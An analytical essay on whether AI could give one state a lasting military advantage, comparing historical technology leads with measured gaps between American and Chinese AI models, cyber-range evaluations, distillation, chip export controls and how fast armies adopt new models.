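If organization matters more than technology, a poorer army might adapt faster than a rich one. Ruzic (2026) argues in *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, a US Army War College article, that this has happened. He compares three ways of acquiring military AI. Western governments try to remove risk before they field a weapon, which typically takes five to ten years. Russia sends imperfect weapons to the front and improves them within weeks. China, in his view, combines Russian speed with advanced technology and large factories. He treats Ukraine separately, as a wartime system in which volunteers, small companies and soldiers develop weapons together.

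Ruzic's main example is Russia's Lancet, an attack drone that costs $30,000 to $35,000. Russia built it under sanctions, with smuggled Western parts, and used it against guns and air-defence systems that often cost millions. He wants the Pentagon to judge weapons by cost per effect, the cost of a programme divided by the number of targets it destroys. A $30 million Reaper drone that destroys 100 targets costs $300,000 per target, while a $30,000 munition that always hits costs a tenth as much.

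Some munitions miss their targets. Russia claims that 77.7% of Lancets hit, which would raise the cost to about $39,000 per hit. If only a quarter hit, it would be $120,000. The Lancet would still look cheaper than the Reaper, but the calculation ignores the Reaper's missiles and surveillance value. It also counts hitting a truck the same as hitting a radar, although deciding what a target is worth is the kind of judgement that Goldfarb and Lindsay describe.

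Ruzic's comparison between countries also has weaknesses. He infers the Chinese model from exercises and published doctrine because China's procurement is secret. He presents Replicator as proof that the Pentagon can work quickly, but Steckler reports that it missed its target by a wide margin. The article includes no case of a poor army at war that failed to adapt, so it cannot show that poverty helps. Ruzic himself says a shortage of technology or talent can make an army worse. Fast adaptation more plausibly comes from urgent pressure from the enemy combined with leaders who tolerate failure, and a rich state can have both.

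An opponent might also exploit slow procedures. Ruzic describes two articles in PLA Daily about "dissipative warfare", which aims to create disorder in an enemy's military, political and economic systems. He reads them as a plan to act faster than Western armies can complete their reviews. Chinese worries about unreliable AI suggest that the PLA may need reviews of its own.

### How much of the delay would last

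People who think AI's speed gives armies an advantage can point to headquarters work, where the gains are already large. A 2025 study by CSIS, a Washington think tank, found that smaller staffs supported by AI produced more options in less time. This finding counts against the claim that armies cannot absorb AI. It counts less strongly against Goldfarb and Lindsay's argument about judgement, because a commander who receives twenty plans instead of three has more to judge.

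The American campaign against Iran is a similar case. Steckler cites an official who said that image-recognition software raised the number of targets American forces could process from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000, and that adding the language model Claude raised it to 5,000. Yet in the first 38 days they struck about 13,000 targets, or roughly 340 a day. Something other than target processing limited the rate of strikes, possibly the supply of aircraft or munitions, the approval process, or a shortage of targets worth hitting.

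Many of the barriers would weaken in a war for survival. Steckler considers what would happen if the United States fought a total war against an equal:

| Barrier | What Steckler expects in a total war |
|---|---|
| Politics | Most resistance disappears early |
| Bureaucracy | Approvals speed up soon afterwards |
| Culture | Leaders cling to familiar weapons at first, then change |
| Testing | It goes faster, but weapons must still be safe enough for their users |
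| Technology | Money and talent help, though the hardest problems may remain |
| Industry | Output grows, but labour stays expensive and batteries, rare earths and basic chips stay scarce |
| Integration | New training, doctrine and supply systems still take time |
| Oversight | Some procedures speed up, but people keep authority over the use of force |

Most of these barriers can therefore be overcome, but slowly, which fits Michael Horowitz's view that adoption depends on organizational change as well as money. The delay can still decide a war. The United States promised F-16 fighters to Ukraine in May 2023, and the first arrived in August 2024. A war over an island might end before either side could retrain its forces, so both would fight with what their units already knew how to use.

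A slower state gains little from a great power's organizational obstacles if it faces the same ones and has less money to overcome them. It gains more if it is small, under threat and willing to let soldiers and engineers change weapons without permission from the capital. Its advantage shrinks as the war goes on and the great power learns. Judgement is a more lasting limit, because a state cannot settle what a war is for by practising or spending more.

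## What the historical analogies show

Armies have used advanced AI in only a few wars, so people on both sides of this debate argue from older technologies. They most often cite the Gulf War of 1991 as an example of a decisive technological gap.

### The Gulf War

Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to show what a lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology can do. Iraq occupied Kuwait in August 1990, and an American-led coalition of 795,000 troops drove the Iraqi army out early the next year in about six weeks. The coalition spent most of that time bombing, and the ground war lasted 100 hours. Aschenbrenner counts 292 coalition dead against 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis, and 31 lost coalition tanks against more than 3,000 Iraqi ones. He credits the coalition's guided bombs, early stealth aircraft, and tank sights that worked at night and in dust storms.

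Nobody knows exactly how many soldiers Iraq had in the area. Aschenbrenner writes that the coalition barely matched Iraq's numbers. The political scientist Stephen Biddle (1996), in *Victory Misunderstood*, thinks the coalition clearly outnumbered the Iraqis overall, though not in several of the most important battles. He counts 240 coalition dead, or fewer than one for every 3,000 soldiers. Israel lost soldiers at more than ten times that rate in its quick victory in 1967. The most accurate published forecast of coalition losses was three times too high, and most forecasts were more than ten times too high.

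After the Gulf War, many American analysts concluded that a "revolution in military affairs" had begun, in which precision strikes and better information would replace tank battles. The Chinese military largely agreed. According to The Diplomat's *What the Gulf War Teaches About the Future of War* (2018), Chinese military documents mention the need for better soldiers, but their main lesson is that the services must fight together.

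Biddle argues that technology produced such a lopsided result only in combination with Iraqi mistakes and coalition skill. Bombing alone doesn't explain it, because about 2,000 Iraqi tanks survived the air campaign and the Republican Guard, Iraq's elite force, fought back. On 26 February three American cavalry troops, with 68 armoured vehicles between them, attacked a Guard brigade in a sandstorm near the map line 73 Easting. They destroyed 113 armoured vehicles and lost one to enemy fire.

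Better tanks don't explain the coalition's low loss rate either. The US Marines drove 1960s tanks without thermal sights and still lost fewer tanks than the Army did. In exercises in the Mojave Desert, units with the Army's best tank almost always lost to a well-trained American force simulating an enemy with T-72s, the tank Iraq's Republican Guard used. Skill alone doesn't explain the low losses, since British forces were much more skilled than the Italians in North Africa in 1941 but had a loss rate at least ten times the coalition's.

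The Guard made basic mistakes. It piled loose sand around its tanks instead of digging them into the ground. The sand marked the tanks' positions and could not stop a shell. The Guard's forward observers gave no warning, so many crews were not in their tanks when the attack came. Weeks of bombing had made the lack of warning more harmful, because crews had learned to run for shelter when they heard explosions.

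The Institute for Defense Analyses, an American research organization, and the US Army had rebuilt the battle in a computer. Biddle compared simulations that changed the Americans' advantages and the Iraqis' mistakes:

| American advantages | Iraqi mistakes | American vehicles lost |
|---|---|---|
| All, as in the real battle | Poor positions and no warning | 2 |
| All | No warning | 5 |
| All | Poor positions | about 2 |
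| All | Neither | almost 50 |
| No thermal sights | Poor positions and no warning | 16 |
| No thermal sights | Poor positions | 39 |
| No thermal sights or control of the air | Poor positions and no warning | 40 |
| All the technology, but a strung-out formation | Poor positions and no warning | more than 25 |

When the Iraqis made neither mistake, the Americans lost over 70% of their vehicles and Iraqi losses fell from 86 to about 30. The Americans' thermal sights could see 1,600 metres further than the Iraqis', but this was useless against tanks that stayed below ground until the attackers came close.

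This is only partly good news for a slower state. Correcting one mistake and leaving the other made almost no difference, so an army that faced the full range of American technology had to do nearly everything right. Biddle describes technology as a wedge that widens the gap between skilled and unskilled armies but makes little difference between two skilled ones. If AI works the same way, it would help the United States much more against an unskilled army than against a skilled one.

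The simulations cover one battle and two mistakes, and they measure the winner's losses rather than who wins the war. Biddle also accepts that future weapons might not fit the pattern. The blog post *Biddle* (2006) points out that Biddle's later book, *Military Power* (2004), concedes that the coalition's technology would probably have won the 1991 war anyway. A more skilful Iraqi army might have inflicted much heavier losses on the coalition without preventing its victory.

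In the same book, Biddle found that opponents in land wars from 1956 to 1992 were on average less than three years apart in technology. If Aschenbrenner's estimate is right, the gap in 1991 was roughly seven to ten times the average. Aschenbrenner doesn't explain how he measured the gap, and it was smaller in tanks, since the T-72 entered service in the early 1970s and the best American tank of the war in the mid-1980s. Either way, few wars of that period had very large gaps, so Biddle's evidence isn't enough to determine what a lead of several decades would do.

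Like a thermal sight, AI that finds targets helps most against an enemy who is careless about exposure. But AI might also help a weak army avoid mistakes, which a thermal sight cannot do. Biddle notes that even a dead observer can give warning if commanders agree to treat a missed radio check as an alarm. A very simple program could detect the missed check.

The coalition also had advantages an AI-equipped army might not have. It spent more than five months assembling its forces nearby while Iraq waited, and no great power supplied Iraq during the fighting. Rochlin and Demchak cite critics who thought the war looked more like a structured training exercise after the first few days of air combat. The coalition also sought only to force Iraq out of Kuwait, and Saddam Hussein stayed in power for another twelve years.

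### Colonial conquest

European colonial conquest is better evidence that a technological lead can bring lasting political control. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, cites it as one of several cases in which general technologies changed the balance of power more than particular weapons did. The paper relies on the historian Daniel Headrick, whose *The Tools of Empire* (1981) explains how steamships, quinine and modern firearms extended European power in the nineteenth century.

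Sailing warships could control a coast, but they struggled to go up a river against the current. Steamships could travel upriver, and in 1842 they helped a British fleet up the Yangtze to where the river meets the Grand Canal, which carried grain to Beijing. China signed a peace treaty within weeks. In West Africa the main obstacle was malaria. Of 48 Europeans who joined an expedition up the Niger in 1832, only nine survived. In 1854 another expedition's members took quinine every day, and all the Europeans came back alive.

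Firearms made the fighting one-sided. At Omdurman in Sudan in 1898, about 26,000 British, Egyptian and Sudanese troops with modern rifles, machine guns and artillery fought an army of around 50,000. They killed some 11,000 and lost fewer than 50 men.

Most African states had no factories that could make modern guns, and in 1890 European governments agreed to restrict the sale of these guns across much of the continent. The conquerors therefore kept their lead for decades. Besides better weapons, the British depended on recruiting and organizing soldiers from Egypt and Sudan, who made up about two thirds of the army at Omdurman.

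Conquest failed where the defenders could buy the same weapons. Emperor Menelik II of Ethiopia imported large numbers of rifles, some of them from Italy, and used them to destroy an Italian army at Adwa in 1896. He also had far more men, perhaps 100,000 against fewer than 20,000. Italy then recognized Ethiopia's independence. Forty years later, Italy returned with aircraft and poison gas and conquered the country, but held it for only five years.

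A better-armed force could also lose a battle through carelessness. In 1879 some 20,000 Zulus, most of whom carried spears, overran a British camp at Isandlwana that its commanders had not fortified, and killed about 1,300 men. Britain replaced its losses, which the Zulus could not do, and defeated the Zulu kingdom within six months.

Japan gained the most from copying. American steam warships forced it to open its ports in the 1850s. It then imported machines, hired foreign instructors, built its own industry and defeated Russia in 1905. In many colonies, the reversal came much later and for political reasons. When France left Algeria in 1962, it still had far better weapons than the rebels, but more than seven years of war had worn out the French public's support.

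The comparison with AI is strongest for Aschenbrenner's scenario, in which the leader is decades ahead and others cannot build what it has. The example of quinine suggests that the decisive invention may not be a weapon. The comparison is weaker for today's military AI, because a small state can buy drones and run some AI models on ordinary computers. Some slower states also have nuclear weapons now, whereas no African kingdom could threaten London or Paris.

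### The American nuclear monopoly

Aschenbrenner compares superintelligence with the atomic bomb and expects those who have it to dominate those who do not. Pruet and colleagues also consider the early Cold War perhaps the closest historical parallel, but their reason is that several powerful technologies arrived together, governments needed decades to build new institutions for them, and the world avoided disaster partly through luck.

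For four years the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. It dropped two on Japan in August 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its first in August 1949. In July 1949 the CIA still thought the most likely date for a Soviet bomb was mid-1953. Spies had shortened the delay by giving the Soviet Union the design of an American plutonium bomb, which its scientists copied.

The United States made few visible gains from its monopoly on nuclear weapons between 1945 and 1949. During those years the Soviet Union installed communist governments across Eastern Europe, rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy, and blockaded West Berlin for eleven months. Fear of the bomb may have stopped Stalin from going further, for example by shooting down the aircraft that supplied Berlin, but there is no way to be sure.

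The United States did not use its nuclear monopoly to defeat the Soviet Union, partly because its arsenal was small. In mid-1948 it had about 50 bombs, none of them assembled, and its bombers needed bases near the Soviet Union. The Soviet army might have responded to an attack by overrunning Western Europe. American leaders were also unwilling to start another war. The philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested threatening the Soviet Union while the monopoly lasted, but President Truman's government did not try it.

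The American atomic monopoly of the 1940s counts against the idea that sole possession of a devastating weapon automatically gives a state control over its rivals, but it counts less against Aschenbrenner's full argument. Having 50 atomic bombs did not help American scientists design the next weapon, whereas superintelligent AI researchers could improve themselves and invent other things. If they could also build a large arsenal in months, the leader might not face the shortage that limited the United States in 1948, though it would still have to decide whether to attack.

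### Tanks and aircraft carriers

People who want rapid military change often cite France's defeat in 1940. Biddle writes that believers in the revolution in military affairs warned that American forces with outdated ideas could suffer the same fate. Andrew Krepinevich, who worked for years in a Pentagon office that studies long-term competition, gives innovation an even larger role. In the subtitle of his book *The Origins of Victory*, he claims that disruptive military innovation determines the fates of great powers (reviewed in the Washington Free Beacon's *In a War Against China, America Could Be the Underdog*).

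When Germany attacked in May 1940, it had about 2,500 tanks and France had more than 3,000, many of them with thicker armour. But France spread a large share of its tanks among the infantry, and many had no radio. Germany concentrated its tanks in ten divisions with their own infantry, artillery and engineers, and commanders could redirect these divisions by radio during a battle. France signed an armistice six weeks after the attack began.

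Britain invented the tank and the aircraft carrier but lost its lead in using them. It sent the first tanks into battle in 1916 and finished the first carrier with a full-length flight deck in 1918. When war began in 1939, it had seven carriers, while Japan had six and the United States had five. But the Royal Air Force controlled the navy's aircraft for most of the years between the wars and gave priority to other types. The American navy spent those years testing carriers in war games and exercises, and learned to launch many aircraft at once.

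Japan went furthest and put six carriers into a single fleet, which attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941 with about 350 aircraft. The advantage was brief because Japan lost four of the six carriers at the Battle of Midway six months later and could not replace ships and trained pilots as fast as the United States could.

Germany's advantage lasted somewhat longer. When it invaded the Soviet Union in 1941, the Soviets had over 20,000 tanks, many of them old or broken down. They lost most of them that year. France had collapsed after a smaller disaster, but the Soviet Union had room to retreat and factories beyond Germany's reach, so it had time to learn. In 1943 it stopped a large German tank offensive at Kursk.

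These cases support Goldfarb and Lindsay's view that organization limits what a technology can do. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the US Navy, made a similar point about AI to Pruet and colleagues, comparing an armed force that cannot absorb it to a person at a feast whose jaw is wired shut. But carriers are an imperfect analogy for AI. Navies had twenty years of peace to experiment with them, and a carrier that entered service in 1927 was still useful in 1942. An AI model may be out of date within a year, so an army could still be working out how to use one when a rival got its successor.

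### A second Great Divergence

A more recent analogy is the "Great Divergence," historians' term for the period when the industrializing countries became much richer than the rest of the world. The Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), a paper by the White House's economists, examines whether AI could cause another. It reports that private investment in AI from 2013 to 2024 exceeded $470 billion in the United States, compared with roughly $50 billion in the European Union.

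The council makes an economic argument, not a military one. The estimates it collects range from an increase in output of about 1% after ten years to one of 45%. If AI raised American output by 7% and no other country gained anything, the American share of world output would rise from 25% to 26%. A 45% increase would raise it to 33% under the same unrealistic assumption. Both shares are below the half that Davidson's argument requires.

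The council also cites an estimate by the economist Robin Hanson that growth could reach 45% a year if machines did all human work. If one country grew this fast while the rest of the world grew at 3%, its share of world output would rise from a quarter to half in a little over three years. But the council mostly leaves AI of this kind out of its analysis, so its paper is not evidence that such growth is coming. The paper also ends by praising the president's AI policies, which gives the council a reason to stress America's lead.

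The original divergence had military consequences, but they came slowly. James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769, more than seventy years before British steamers went up the Yangtze. The council itself notes that investments in information technology in the 1970s and 1980s produced much of their benefit only in the 1990s. Britain was the first country to industrialize, but it did not stay ahead. By 1900 the United States and Germany each made more steel than Britain.

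### Size, time and the chance to copy

The cases differ in how far apart the two sides were and in how much time the weaker side had:

| Case | Size of the gap | How long the lead lasted | How the weaker side responded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gulf War | 20 to 30 years, by Aschenbrenner's estimate | Longer than the war | Iraq had no time to adapt |
| Colonial conquest | Often several decades | Half a century or more in much of Africa | Ethiopia bought weapons, and Japan built an industry |
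| Nuclear monopoly | One side had no bomb | Four years | The Soviet Union copied the bomb |
| Tanks and carriers | Small in equipment, large in use | Six months for Japan, two to three years for Germany | The survivors learned and outproduced the leader |
| Industrial Revolution | Large | About a century for Britain | Germany and the United States overtook Britain |

A technological lead brought the greatest gains when it was large and the weaker side could neither copy it nor hold out long enough to adapt. The length of the war mattered as much as the length of the lead. A two-year lead was enough to defeat France but not the Soviet Union. In these respects, a small, isolated state facing an AI-equipped great power resembles Iraq in 1991, and a large industrial state resembles the Soviet Union in 1941.

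None of these leads gave one state control of the world. Even Britain at its height ruled only about a quarter of the world's land, and other great powers had steamships and machine guns too. History therefore contains no example of a decisive strategic advantage, which is a reason to doubt that one is likely. But this doesn't show that one is impossible, because no country has ever had a lead like the one Aschenbrenner imagines.

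The choice of cases also affects the lesson. In *Desert Storm and the Lessons of Learning*, Collins (1992) expected the Gulf War to rank with "1914," "Munich" and "Vietnam" as a source of lessons for policymakers. Victories can mislead policymakers as badly as defeats. The CIA's cheap overthrow of Guatemala's government in 1954 encouraged it to try something similar in Cuba in 1961, but the landing at the Bay of Pigs failed within three days.

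Americans continued to draw selective lessons from their wars after 1991. Malkasian writes in *Long-term Implications of Gulf War on US Strategy and Concepts* that the air campaigns in Bosnia and Kosovo strengthened the belief that air power could achieve American goals, although local ground forces also fought in both wars. The losses in Mogadishu in 1993 had less effect on that belief. Selective lists of wars can support opposite conclusions about technology. Omdurman, France in 1940 and Kuwait suggest that the side with better technology wins quickly, while Vietnam, Algeria and the American war against Iran in 2026 suggest the opposite.

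A fairer test would compare every war in which one side had much better technology, including little-known ones. *A new data set on arms technology adoption 1816 2023*, by Hariri and Wingender, records when states adopted new weapons, which would help researchers measure the gap between opponents. They would still need a way to measure how skillfully each side used its weapons, since France had adopted the tank by 1940 and still lost to Germany.

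## How long a lead in AI lasts

Germany's advantage in tank warfare and the American nuclear monopoly each lasted a few years. A lead in AI models may not last as long, since a rival can copy software without building tank factories or enriching uranium.

Horowitz (2018) argues in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* that how long a lead lasts depends on where military AI comes from. He regards AI as an enabling technology, more like electricity or the combustion engine than a missile. Such a technology spreads faster if it is cheap, has civilian buyers, and can be used by armies without reorganizing much. Railways spread quickly in the nineteenth century because merchants wanted to ship goods, so no army could keep a lead in them for long. Stealth aircraft have no civilian market, and few countries have managed to copy them.

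If armies can use commercial AI with few changes, companies in many countries will copy each advance, and the first army to use it will gain little. Rivals would then have software of similar quality and compete through numbers, training and tactics. But if armies need AI that companies have no reason to build, rivals must steal or reinvent it, and the leaders keep their lead for longer. One of Horowitz's examples is software that coordinates a whole battle at machine speed, which has no obvious civilian counterpart. Even image recognition may need extra protection against jamming and false signals when an army uses it. He thinks specially built AI would limit the competition to powers such as the United States, China and Russia.

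Military AI in 2026 combines commercial and military work. Companies build the general models, including Claude, which American forces have used. The military work is connecting a model to secret data, radars and weapons, and a rival that obtains an equally good model would still lack those connections. The published measurements of AI leads cover only the models.

### How far behind the followers are

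Some researchers compare closed models, which customers can use only through services the developer controls, with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Others compare American models with Chinese ones. The two comparisons overlap because the strongest open-weight models in recent tests are Chinese.

The broadest figures come from Epoch AI, a research institute, and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects the institute's measurements, including a general index that combines many tests. CAISI (2026) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in five fields. The main British source on hacking is the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

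| Source and date | What the tests cover | Follower | Lag behind the leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | Cyber, software, science, reasoning and mathematics | DeepSeek V4 Pro | about 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General index | Best open-weight models since January | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

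A lag in months shows how long ago the leaders had the same ability, but not how much better they are now. CAISI's method can give an idea of that. It treats models like students taking an exam. Each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is:

p = 1/(1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

CAISI scores AI models' ability in points, and a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5 has about 14 times DeepSeek's odds. On a task that DeepSeek solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time. If DeepSeek already solves a task 95% of the time, GPT-5.5 can improve on that by less than five percentage points. A lead of a few months can therefore matter much more on hard tasks than on easy ones.

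The gap between the models also varies by field, which the single score doesn't show. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek both got 96% in one mathematics contest, but in a set of hacking challenges GPT-5.5 solved 71% and DeepSeek an estimated 32%.

The measured lag also depends on the choice of tests. DeepSeek's own results put its model about two months behind the leaders. CAISI chose its tests in advance and included some that are not public, which are harder for a developer to train for. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, finds that public tests understate the lag of open models by almost a factor of two. It also warns that private tests may overstate the lag, because the people who run them often use outside hosting companies, which may run the Chinese models badly.

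The sources also disagree on whether the gap is growing. CAISI's trend lines show the American lead increasing, but The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* points out that an independent index shows a roughly constant gap, and suggests that CAISI may have a political agenda. AISI found that the gap on cyber tasks had narrowed from the 6 to 10 months it measured through most of 2025.

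The Chinese company Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model in July 2026. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 had beaten the best American models in tests of front-end coding, the programming of what users see on a website. A week later, British and American government testers found K3 far behind in hacking.

All of these comparisons use models that the testers could access, so they exclude anything a company or army keeps secret. None of them tests whether a model can find a hidden missile launcher or plan a river crossing.

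### What models did on the cyber ranges

Hacking tests come closest to a military operation. AISI's cyber range "The Last Ones" is a simulated company network with about 20 machines. A model starts with access to the network and must complete a chain of 32 steps without human help. AISI estimates that an expert would need about 20 hours.

In April 2026, two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest gains in cyber ability that AISI has seen. GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks from start to finish, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

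*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the later Chinese models GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 reached steps 11 and 17 of the test cyberattack on average, while the leading American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and the most capable models did so in six or seven.

One success in ten attempts is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. If the true rate is one in ten and the attempts are independent, an attacker needs 22 for a 90% chance of at least one success. Making that many attempts is easy in a simulation, but on a real network each failure might alert the defenders.

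The difference was larger in ExploitBench, a test based on 41 flaws in the engine that runs programs inside the Chrome browser. The most serious result in the test is the ability to run any code on the victim's machine. The most capable models achieved this for 20 of the 41 flaws on average, while Kimi K3 achieved it for none.

The range is easier to attack than a real target because nobody defends it, setting off alarms has no consequences for the model, and the designers built in a path for the attack. UK AISI and CAISI conclude only that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks once somebody has given it a way in. An army's command network should be much harder to attack.

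A follower's model can be dangerous before it catches up with the leader's. Software developers often publish the code for a security fix before users receive the update. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The attacks required only one click from the user. Any state can download an open-weight model, so an army without its own AI laboratory could try the same thing.

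### How distillation helps followers

Followers probably stay close to the leaders partly through distillation, in which a developer trains one model, the student, on the answers of another, the teacher. For example, a company that wants its model to write better software can send thousands of programming problems to the teacher through the same paid service that any customer uses. It discards any program that does not run and trains its own model on the remaining answers, along with the reasoning steps if the teacher displays them.

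The company then trains the student to reproduce the remaining answers. If the teacher's answer consists of the words w₁, w₂ and so on, training adjusts the student's parameters to make this sum as small as possible:

−Σ log p(wₜ | question, w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)

Here p is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's next word. The sum shrinks as the student becomes more likely to write what the teacher wrote. Finally, the company tests the student for weaknesses and collects new problems to address them. The company can distil a closed model because it never needs the teacher's parameters.

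Elbaum (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, argues that distillation, which trains a student model on a teacher model's outputs, weakens American controls on chips. The student can skip much of the most expensive stage of training, in which a model finds patterns in vast amounts of data. He says a 2023 Stanford experiment distilled Meta's Llama model for $600, compared with $82,000 to train Llama itself. But Llama was the student in that experiment and the teacher was an OpenAI model, so the $600 came on top of the cost of training Llama. The experiment showed that distillation can cheaply teach a trained model to follow instructions, but not that it can replace the original training.

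Elbaum also cites Arena, which ranks models by users' votes between pairs of answers. The gap there between the best American and Chinese models fell from 17% in 2023 to 2.7%. He calls distillation a major cause, which is plausible, but Chinese developers also improved their own methods in those years, and users may find it harder to tell two very good answers apart. To measure distillation's effect, researchers would have to train two otherwise identical models, one with a stronger model's answers and one without.

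Kimi K3's uneven results are a further hint of distillation. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the model's weakness in hacking. The public versions of American models have safeguards against offensive cyber work, so their answers would contain few good examples of it. But the pattern could also appear if Moonshot put more effort into coding.

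A follower cannot distil a model until it has access to that model, so distillation is better for staying a few months behind the leader than for overtaking it. Distillation also becomes harder if developers detect and block customers who collect answers in bulk.

### Export controls on chips

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent the same chips in data centres abroad. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule against this. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), exporters now need a licence to supply chips to any data centre that will give a company based in China, or in one of about 20 other countries, more computing power than about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide.

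The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which the department considers likely routes for smuggling. American companies there are exempt if they report what they do.

The rule took effect on 19 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). Data centres that already serve such companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule is interim, and the department is accepting comments on it. The House of Representatives has also passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

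It is too early to see the rule's effect on Chinese models. A company limited to 750 chips per data centre could run a good model there, but would struggle to train one that competes with the leaders. But the rule does not affect chips already in China or chips that China makes, and smuggling may continue. Mint's *Nvidia chip row* mentions an alleged scheme to send servers worth $2.5 billion to China through intermediaries.

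Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind as the controls tighten and American companies resist distillation. That is only a month more than the gap CAISI measured in the spring, and far less than the years-long lead that Aschenbrenner's argument about new weapons depends on.

### Owning a model and running it in a war

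Horowitz wrote in 2018 that running a trained model takes far less computing power than training it. This is true of a single answer, but an army at war might want millions of answers a day, which together could take a lot of computing power.

In an invented example, two states have the same model, and each of their chips can process 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words) a second. An attack that uses 100 million tokens, AISI's limit for one attempt on its range, would occupy one chip for about 14 hours. A state with 750 chips could make about 1,300 such attacks a day, and a state with 100,000 chips could make over 170,000. The larger state could also analyze far more video and test far more plans.

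More computing power can also make the same model better at a single task. In a Lyptus Research study described in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months*, GPT-5.3 Codex could handle hacking tasks that take a person 3.1 hours when it had two million tokens, and 10.5 hours when it had ten million. The study found that the length of task models can handle has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. On that trend, using five times as many tokens had the same effect as about ten months of progress, longer than any gap in the table above. A state with plenty of chips can therefore extend a short lead in models, but if it depends on rented chips, it may lose them when a war starts.

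Small AI jobs are already cheap. AISI estimates that an attempt using 100 million tokens costs $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models from no more than a year earlier. A slower state with a shortage of chips would be limited in how much it could do at once, but it could still run good models in a headquarters or a small hacking unit.

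### Restricted models and faster research

Developers can lengthen a lead by restricting access to their strongest models. UK AISI and CAISI tested the American models without the safeguards that the public versions have. A foreign army that rents one of these models should therefore get less help with hacking than the test results suggest. Anthropic went further with Mythos Preview, which it at first offered only to selected organizations.

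Elbaum proposes that the Pentagon do something similar on purpose, by placing liaison officers in the leading AI companies to look for breakthroughs in unreleased models. The armed forces would get exclusive access to these models for a time before their public release. This would give them a head start and, until then, prevent followers from training their own models on the new models' outputs.

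Restricting one model does not stop another company from matching it. GPT-5.5 came out in the same month as Mythos Preview, and by August four publicly released closed models had completed "The Last Ones". Secrecy works better if every leading company agrees to it or a government requires it.

A short lead can help defenders even after followers catch up, because the repairs made during it remain useful. AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as time to prepare, because defenders with the best closed models can find and repair flaws before attackers have a model that can exploit them.

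AI could also lengthen leads by speeding up AI research. Aschenbrenner expects this to turn a lead of a few months into a lead of a technological generation. OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese developers all say that their models already speed up their own work, according to The Decoder. The lead would lengthen only if the leader sped up more than the follower.

Suppose a country is six months ahead of its rival, and AI doubles the leader's pace of research for a year while the rival continues at the old pace. The leader makes 24 months' worth of ordinary progress and the rival makes 12, so the lead grows to 18 months' worth. If AI doubles the pace of both, the leader stays six months' worth of ordinary progress ahead, but the rival now needs only three months to cover that distance. Faster research can therefore shorten the time a follower needs to catch up to the leader's current position, if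 followers can use AI nearly as well as leaders.

Horowitz thought it unlikely that one country would get so far ahead in artificial general intelligence that others could not catch up. He wrote before AI models did much research, and his article was mainly about narrower systems.

### Months for models, years for armies

A better model does nothing for an army until the army uses it. Let L be the leader's advantage in models, in months, and let A₁ and A₂ be the months that the leader and the follower need to put a new model into service. The leader is ready after A₁ months and the follower after L + A₂, so the leader is alone in using the new capability for:

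L + A₂ − A₁ months

| Lead in models | Leader's adoption time | Follower's adoption time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 24 months | 24 months | Leader alone for 6 months |
| 6 months | 24 months | 12 months | Follower ready 6 months earlier |
| 6 months | 3 months | 24 months | Leader alone for 27 months |
| 24 months | 24 months | 12 months | Leader alone for 12 months |

A country gains no military advantage from a six-month lead in AI if its rival takes at least six months less to put new models into use. This could easily happen. The Pentagon's Replicator programme fell far short of its target, while Ukraine learned to approve new drones quickly. Horowitz gives the older example of Prussia. Every European country had railways, rifles and the telegraph at about the same time in the mid-nineteenth century, but Prussia was the first to combine them to move and concentrate an army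 quickly.

If both sides are equally slow, the leader still gets a six-month advantage, but has to wait two years for it. The advantage matters only if the war takes place during those six months.

Once an army has connected its data, sensors and weapons to software that can accept a new model, it can replace the model in weeks, as the Pentagon's 30-day rule intends. It can then stay several months ahead of its rival for as long as its country's companies do. These connections take years to build and resemble the specially built military AI that Horowitz expected to spread slowly. A rival with an equally good model but no such connections would remain slower.

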